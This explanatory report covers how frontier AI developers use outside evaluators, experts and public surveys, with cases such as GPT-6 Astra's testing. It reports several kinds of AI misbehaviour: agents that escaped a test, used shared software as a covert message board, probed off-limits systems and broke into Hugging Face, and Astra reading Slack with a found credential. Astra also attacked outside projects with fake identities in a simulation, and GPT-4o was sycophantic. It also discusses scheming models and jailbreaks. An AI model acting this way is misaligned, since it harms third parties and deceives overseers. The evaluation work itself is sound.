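# Outside Input and Third-Party Evaluation in Frontier AI Development

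## Who are the outsiders, and why involve them?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a few companies train such models. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its use and release, and it starts out knowing far more than anyone else about what the model can do. Outside input and third-party evaluation are attempts to narrow that gap. Some developers ask the public and experts how a model should behave, let independent organisations test it, or take reports from people it has harmed, though much of this still depends on the developer's consent.

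The hardest disputes are about who should lead assessments of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Leading an assessment means choosing the question, designing and running the test, and stating the conclusion. Outsiders who advise on a company's own test, or check it afterwards, have a much smaller role, but "external testing" can refer to both roles.

### One model's path to release

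OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Earlier that year, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened the defences around its training systems, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

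According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing and safety report published with the model, the company came to suspect that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems unaided. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the versions saved during training, and introduced tests of the model's behaviour that could block internal use. Internal use began with a restricted period before staff could use Astra more broadly for coding. Outside organisations tested pre-release versions. An advisory group inside OpenAI then made a recommendation, and the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for launch.

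Outsiders could get involved at any point on this path. Before training, they could tell the developer what the model should do and which harms to look for. Later, they could test checkpoints during training, check the results that let staff start using the model, or test the finished product. After release, they could report what went wrong. Until recently, however, outside evaluators often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in earlier access, but the Hugging Face attack supports the case for it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

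### Opinions, measurements and reports of harm

The public and subject experts contribute judgements, such as how a model should answer a teenager who asks about dieting, or which steps towards a biological weapon are so hard that help with them would matter. For instance, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when it set provisional danger thresholds for new biology tests on Astra. These judgements have no answer key, so the results depend heavily on whom the developer asks.

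Third-party evaluators are private or governmental organisations outside the developer that test a model or the developer's practices. They contribute measurements. These can be wrong, but others with the same access can check them by repeating the test.

People affected by a model can report harms, including ones that no test designer thought of. In one simulated task, Astra found a credential inside a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user for permission. In a real office, the colleagues whose messages it read would have had the most reason to object, even though they weren't using the model.

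One person can do more than one of these things. A virologist might tell OpenAI at a workshop what worries her, which is an opinion, and also measure what the model knows by writing exam questions for it and scoring its answers.

The evaluators that matter most here are these:

- METR, a US non-profit, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning that a model deceives its developer or covertly works against it.
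- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds open tools for examining how models behave and why.
- SecureBio, also a non-profit, studies catastrophic biological risks and tests what models know about dangerous biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests for misuse, autonomous action and weak safeguards, among other things.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, sits within the Department of Commerce.

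Commercial firms do similar work. Irregular, for example, tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Outside evaluation of frontier AI is a recent practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's support for independent tests of early checkpoints to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. One of the testers was the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The British institute started work that November, under the name AI Safety Institute. By the time it wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it had published results on four large language models, carried out several pre-deployment tests and begun to arrange joint testing with its US counterpart. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI coordinated outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. In 2026 evaluators began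 to work inside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's later pilot for embedded evaluators looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

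### Evaluation, red teaming, verification and audit

Four terms for outside checking come up often, and people use them loosely. Astra's refusal to help with forbidden cyberattacks can illustrate all four.

An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the organisation running it. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

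Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards through a special interface that showed them the stage at which a filter had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true. An outsider who ran the same prompts on the same version of Astra and again got 91.5% would have verified that figure, but would not have shown whether the prompts were any good.

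An audit checks a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard, using non-public information. Here the auditor might read the logs of blocked requests, interview the staff who handle warnings, and compare what the staff do with the company's published policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the umbrella term for evaluation and verification, and treats an audit as one systematic kind of assessment.

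Organizations still use the term "red teaming" differently. AISI uses "expert red teaming" for sessions in which specialists explore both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. OpenAI reserves "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards and calls exploring capabilities "subject-matter expert probing". Because the same term can cover different work, it helps to check what the testers did.

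### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators cannot safely test the harm itself, so they test a substitute and then argue, in several steps, from the substitute to the harm.

In biology, OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat, so it tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. One such test has 322 questions from SecureBio, written by virologists. The 36 experts who took it averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its danger threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% when every refusal was counted as correct to give a cautious upper figure. SecureBio ran its own test, excluded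 the refused questions, and got 57.8%. All three scores are far above the threshold, but in a closer case the method of counting could determine whether a model crosses it, and whoever leads the assessment chooses that method.

Refusals are one reason evaluators work hard on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to draw out a model's full ability. They often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request. Even then, a low score shows only that these testers did not get more out of the model in the time they had.

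Test scores lead to action only if someone has decided beforehand what should follow from them. Developers do this in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests for this level, so OpenAI treated it as High and kept the matching safeguards. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. Safeguards then had to cover the company's internal use as well as the public release. OpenAI delayed parts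 of the development and release, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

The decision still took judgement. OpenAI's specialists had watched Astra build a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours and adapt it to the official stable version in 12 more. Irregular's separate tests produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results don't contradict each other because the set-ups differed, but the developer's own evidence was more alarming here. A framework also doesn't settle every decision. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in 2026, largely because of the model's skill at cyberattack, and stated that its framework had not required this.

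### Why involve outsiders

The most familiar reason to involve outsiders is the developer's conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Many of them work for organisations that carry out assessments and would benefit if more were done, but the incentive they describe is clear even without their account.

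Outsiders may also know things that the developer does not. SecureBio can call on virologists, and a state body such as AISI can use sensitive information about threats to national security. But few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skill to test how dangerous somebody could make a model by retraining it. When OpenAI wanted to know this about its freely downloadable gpt-oss model, it therefore ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure.

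Outside evaluators can also find behaviour that a developer's own tests miss, because they may have different ideas about what to try. OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard security exercises to see whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, and Astra never did. AISI built a simulated exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In that test, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for instance by offering them malicious code or inventing identities to deceive their developers. OpenAI reported that this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these runs may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

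Developers can also overlook evidence they already have. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity behind the Hugging Face attack, the earliest in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board.

The last reason is public credibility. When Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.1 model posed a low risk in automated AI research, it could also cite consistent findings from METR's tests. Customers, insurers and officials who cannot test a model themselves have some use for such findings, provided they trust the tester. But some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

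### What it costs

Outsiders who see unreleased models can leak the models or what they learned from them. In biology and cybersecurity, the secrets include details that an attacker could use. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. This limits leaks, but it also gives the company being tested some control over what the public learns.

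Testing also takes time. AISI estimates a few days for a light round of automated tests, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its most thorough round takes several weeks and includes full expert red teaming and sometimes studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Those weeks matter to a developer racing its rivals, and if only some companies submit to testing, the careful ones face a delay that the others avoid. Often the developer keeps its launch date and the evaluator gets less time, as when Apollo had three days with Astra.

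The most serious drawback is false reassurance, and short tests make it more likely. Apollo saw little misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and the model's reasoning so often mentioned that this might be a test. AISI considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

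Evaluators may not test the same version of a model that the public gets. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem in the model's safeguards and that red teaming had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI, a government institute, could not properly test the final configuration to verify this. AISI had tested GPT-5.5 before release, but someone who knew only that could wrongly assume it had verified the final safeguards.

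## How do developers gather outside opinion, and does it change the model?

People outside the company can give their opinions before there is a model to test, while the developer is still deciding how it should behave. They might consider whether it should write campaign speeches, or what it should tell someone who wants to stop taking their medication. Developers write down their answers as rules in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

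Both companies have surveyed the public, and both have consulted specialists, from psychologists to clergy. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a less obvious form of public input. In April 2025, those clicks contributed to a change that made the model's behaviour worse.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to train a language model on rules from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes every step from recruiting people to testing the finished model.

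The researchers defined the public as American adults. A survey company recruited 1,002 of them to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because pilot rounds without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably made the answers more useful, but it excluded people whom AI also affects.

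Participants read that a team of AI researchers wanted rules for a chatbot that would behave in line with the public's values. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own for others to vote on. They used a modified version of Polis, an online platform for finding out where large groups agree. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in pilot rounds without examples had often been confused. Seven of these drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution, which could have steered the discussion. Huang and colleagues think the effect was small, since only the earliest voters were more likely to see these statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252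 votes.

Moderators then cut the list to 275. They removed duplicates, insults and gibberish. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything. An AI agent with an email account could report it, so the suggestion would now deserve a proper discussion.

### Counting agreement across groups

The researchers now had to decide which of the 275 statements counted as the public's view. If they had simply ranked them by total support, one large group of like-minded people could have outvoted everyone else. They used a score from Polis instead, known as group-informed or group-aware consensus. Software first sorts the participants into opinion groups, putting people together if they tend to vote alike. For each group, it estimates how likely a random member is to agree with the statement. It then multiplies these estimates together:

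score = the product, over all groups, of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator prevents a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and that member agreed, the group's estimate is 2/3 rather than 1.

Suppose there are two groups, one with 800 voters and one with 200, and everyone votes on two statements:

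| | Agree in the group of 800 | Agree in the group of 200 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 600 | 50 | 65% | 0.19 |
| Statement B | 480 | 120 | 60% | 0.36 |

Statement A scores 601/802 × 51/202, or about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. Statement B scores 481/802 × 121/202, or about 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. B scores higher even though fewer people support it overall, because A has so little support in the smaller group.

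The software found two opinion groups among the real participants. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, far above the score of either statement in the example. A statement reaches the cut-off if about 85% of each group agree with it, and cannot reach it if support in either group is below about 72%.

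*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right. The majority cannot simply impose its wishes, because a large enough group of dissenters can keep a statement out, but the dissenters have no way to get their own priorities in. The score also protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. If blind participants were spread across both opinion groups, their votes on screen readers would carry no extra weight, however much the answer mattered to them. A principle about adapting to people with disabilities did get in, because it was popular in both groups.

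The participants agreed more than one might expect. On the median statement, the share agreeing and the share disagreeing were about 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. However, people can easily agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about what counts as a respectful answer to a question about abortion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that high-level principles can hide this kind of disagreement.

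### From votes to a trained model

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices then guide further training. To suit this method, the researchers merged statements that made the same point and reworded the rest as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

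About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found no statistically significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness. The clearest difference was on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

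The models' answers also differed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public's model declined to answer more often, probably because its principles favoured impartiality. As a result, it matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, even though it was trained on Americans' votes.

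So public input can change a model. But the experiment could not establish whether the model did what the public had asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) still described this as a question that nobody had investigated for specific principles. The paper also cites earlier research in which specific principles steered the finer details of behaviour better than general ones, which is a drawback for a method that tends to select general statements. The participants also did not say what the model should do when two of their principles conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

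### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

The Collective Constitutional AI models were experiments, but the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants the models in its products to behave, so changing it matters more. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people in early 2025. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their views in their own language.

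OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, rather than asking them to vote on principles. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. This avoids some of the vagueness of statements like "be respectful", since people had to react to actual answers. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject it had left out.

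To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how closely people agree with the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and some of the agreement could come from that training instead of the Spec's text.

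OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model searched them for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and tested which changes would bring the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught points that the automated method missed, such as how much people would value a model detecting indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read every response if the survey grew much larger. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans in an internal review. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

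OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. OpenAI clarified that "general" meant content for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the permission applied to any topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same change and two requests that OpenAI did not grant. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was sympathetic but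 postponed this until it had done more research and product work.

In these examples, the public helped clarify a rule OpenAI already had but did not get the two new permissions it asked for. OpenAI had indicated that it would be slower to change the rules with the highest authority, which neither users nor outside software developers can override. It also had a decent argument for rejecting tailored political content. One persuasive message looks harmless, and someone ranking four answers has no reason to think about the danger of sending millions of them. However, OpenAI had designed the survey that way, and it could have told participants about the risk and asked again.

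### What developers did in 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI reused data from the same survey. Participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these into scoring guides in *CoVal*. The cleaned set had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some contradicted each other. For a prompt on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers published the full set and a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

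They then asked 982 people, some of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of the pairs. They are accurate enough to show roughly where a model's answers differ from what a crowd prefers, and the criteria also show why. The scores are less suitable as a training target. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model could learn to game the score with long answers that address every criterion, and that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

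OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. Outsiders have no vote, but OpenAI credits "many changes" to public feedback, which it gets from forms, surveys and published criticism. The company also released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, with results for its models over time. These results help people who want to influence a rule, because they also need to know whether the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) had found that significant gaps remained between what developers promised in such documents and what their models did.

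Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped Anthropic write the new constitution it published in January 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argued that if Anthropic thought the public would find the document inaccessible, it should have written a version better suited to them (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). His argument also applies to public input, because people can only comment on rules they can understand.

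Anthropic also asked its users what they wanted from AI. Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and many wanted more time for life outside work. The group was far larger than in either constitution-style survey, but it included only people who had chosen to use Claude and to answer. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the company turns its research on users into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and better products. An outsider could check this only by knowing which finding led to which change.

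The link between outside opinion and an experiment is clearer in one of Anthropic's smaller projects. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In a session on how people develop good character, the discussion kept returning to mentors, who can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to do wrong. To see whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before taking a consequential action, and rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The idea came from one conversation with people who knew the subject,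 not from a large sample.

### Expert councils and clinicians

Companies also set up standing groups of advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 2025) introduced one made up of researchers who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally while developing parental controls. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also mentions council members with expertise in youth development, and a wider network of physicians that works alongside the council. The council advises on products, research and policy, but OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make" and so can overrule it.

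OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for erotica in ChatGPT hours after the company introduced the council, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. All eight council members warned against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access the mode. At one point, OpenAI's age check was mistaking about 12% of under-age users for adults. The company kept working on the feature, but postponed the launch in early March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month after objections from staff, investors and advisers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*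 (2026) reported. The council's advice may have helped to stop adult mode, but employees and investors also objected, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the advice mattered.

Here the public and the experts wanted different things. Many people in OpenAI's 2025 survey had supported erotica for adults. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that respondents had not considered children's safety or emotional reliance, the two concerns the council later raised. The survey is decent evidence of what adults want for themselves, but weak evidence of how erotica would affect a lonely user after six months or a 14-year-old who gets past the age check. Psychologists and child-safety specialists know more about those effects. A developer that hears from both groups still has to choose between them, and it can usually find one that agrees with what it already wanted to do.

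Experts may have a more lasting effect when they help write a test. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a set of realistic mental health conversations for evaluating AI models, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed specialists. Earlier tests had mostly covered emergencies, but this one also includes everyday situations, such as a difficult relationship or supporting someone else. Because the benchmark is open, other people can run it on later models and see whether the scores improve. A published test that a company's new model fails is harder for the company to ignore than advice from a meeting. Specialists also help write tests for dangerous capabilities, and sometimes run them.

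Some councils have a narrower job. By September 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI's staff wondered how to prepare mathematicians for these results. The company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced an independent group to guide how it reviews and communicates them. This gives mathematicians some influence over how they learn of the results. The decision to build such a model is separate, and OpenAI had started training it in August.

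### When users liked the wrong model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, for instance through flattery or by agreeing too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

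OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last part of training, the model writes answers, and OpenAI adjusts it to produce more like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

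Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, even though its Model Spec had a rule against it. The company launched the new version on the strength of the test results despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

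By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

These clicks influenced the model more directly than any other outside opinion OpenAI gathered, because no committee reviewed them one by one and no researcher turned them into a principle. They were also a poor guide to what people wanted. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer found it pleasant to read, but might well oppose flattery if asked. In the survey that OpenAI published four months later, people strongly agreed with its principles on honesty. Nor can the company learn from a click how an answer affected other people, such as a user's sister who has to deal with an impulsive decision the chatbot encouraged. People need a separate way to report that kind of harm.

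OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. By March 2026, the company listed sycophancy among the behaviours it specifically tests for. The promise to listen to testers is harder to check, because outsiders would only learn that a tester's doubts had stopped a launch if OpenAI told them.

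Sycophancy remains a problem, and not only for OpenAI. Anthropic studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. People who ask for advice on such subjects often want to hear that they are right, so their ratings are least reliable where bad advice could do a lot of damage.

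### Is it participation if the company decides?

Critics can object that all this is for show, because the company picks the participants, writes the questions, and decides how to count the answers and whether to act on them. It can then say that the public helped shape its model. Huang and colleagues themselves draw on earlier work that distinguishes inclusion from participation. Millions of people, for example, have their writing included in a model's training data without having any say in the result. They also worry that asking the public about a chatbot's principles could distract from the lack of public input into how AI companies are run.

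The critics have plenty of evidence. In 2023, Americans' votes determined the content of a constitution, but only for an experimental model. When OpenAI surveyed people about the rules for its actual products, its own staff made the final decisions. Work on adult mode continued for months after the well-being council's unanimous warning. OpenAI itself lists legitimacy among the survey's limitations, because the process was so heavily automated that people may find it hard to follow.

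A company can reply that someone has to be accountable for what the model does. If a new rule leads to harm, the public can blame OpenAI more easily than a thousand anonymous survey participants. A developer may also know about risks that participants don't, as with political targeting. Input can still have an effect without a binding vote, since OpenAI reworded its rule on political content and Anthropic tried out the idea of an outside conscience. Both companies also published their survey data, so critics can look for popular requests that the companies turned down.

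This reply justifies keeping a veto, but not control of every other step. OpenAI could let an independent group choose the prompts, tell participants about the risks on each side, and show them the final wording before adopting it. It could also promise in advance to accept any proposal that reaches a set level of support across groups, or explain publicly why not. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have refused to write tailored political messages, but it would have had to explain its reasons to the people who asked for them, and they could have responded.

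## At which stages of a model's life do third parties test it?

Finding out what a model can do takes tests, and the timing of a test limits what people can do about the result. A warning before training can change which precautions the developer prepares. If the warning comes a week before launch, the developer can still delay the launch or tighten the safeguards. After launch, a warning mostly helps customers and whoever is building the next model.

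Outsiders also do different jobs at different times. OpenAI uses them in three ways. In an independent evaluation, they apply their own methods to a model and reach their own conclusions. In a methodology review, they examine the company's tests and evidence without repeating the work. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and answer a survey about how much it helped. Independent evaluation comes closest to letting outsiders lead, and OpenAI's examples of it come from the period before a release.

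### Before training

Before a model exists, outsiders can help decide what to test it for. This is called threat modelling, and it means working out, step by step, how an AI model could contribute to a disaster.

AISI starts from a route to harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and asks which abilities would remove an obstacle to it. It looks for tests of those abilities and aims to decide in advance which results would be too high. The route also affects the details of a test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users. AISI has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is poor evidence about the others.

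A mistake at this stage is hard to repair, because evaluators may then spend months measuring the wrong thing. Governments have an advantage here, since detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about attackers, but private groups do this work too. In June 2026, Apollo Research published a map of the ways automating AI research could lead to people losing control of AI. Work like this can affect which thresholds a developer writes into its safety framework and which defences it builds before it needs them. But the conclusions are informed guesses, because nobody can measure the model yet.

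A methodology review can correct a test at any stage, as long as the developer is still willing to change the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a good example because the company could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain gpt-oss to reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. It spent several weeks sharing its methods and records of its test runs with outside reviewers, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. However, the reviewers could learn only what OpenAI's experiment was able to show.

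### During training

A model can change a great deal during training, and outsiders see little of this. OpenAI shares early checkpoints with evaluators, but mainly to inform its release decisions rather than to trace how a model's behaviour develops. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for tracing that development.

The argument is about scheming. A test of the finished model can expose a schemer that misbehaves while people are watching, or one whose reasoning people understand well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. The test fails if the model is both careful and hard to understand, but an earlier version may have been neither. For example, a tendency to seek power could appear openly halfway through training and then vanish, either because training removed it or because the model learned to hide it. Someone who sees only the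 final checkpoint would not know to ask which had happened.

Apollo wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions. Testing successive checkpoints could show when a behaviour appeared, and examining the data could show why. If a faulty set of examples taught the model to cheat, the developer can replace those examples fairly easily, but a slight incentive to cheat spread over hundreds of training tasks is much harder to remove.

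The developer's decisions matter because its fixes can hide a problem. If staff notice alarming reasoning in a model, they might train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide alarming thoughts. Outsiders could spot this pattern only if the company kept a log of what it saw and how it responded.

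Tests during training can produce results early enough to change the model itself. The developer can return to a version from before the problem appeared, fix the faulty task and resume training. Testing can also run alongside training, so it need not delay the launch. However, outsiders would see some of the company's most valuable secrets, and nobody knows which test would catch a real schemer because nobody has yet watched one emerge. Apollo acknowledges both problems and is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It plans to run such tests itself, but for now developers do most of this work on their own models.

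### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to cheat on a test rather than pursuing a secret long-term goal. Even so, the attack is strong evidence that a test of the final checkpoint can come too late.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began in May, during training. OpenAI had set up many training tasks to prevent agents from contacting one another or going online, but the agents found ways to do both and used a piece of shared software as a message board. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model. It found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both become more common during the run, and that training had then reinforced the probing.

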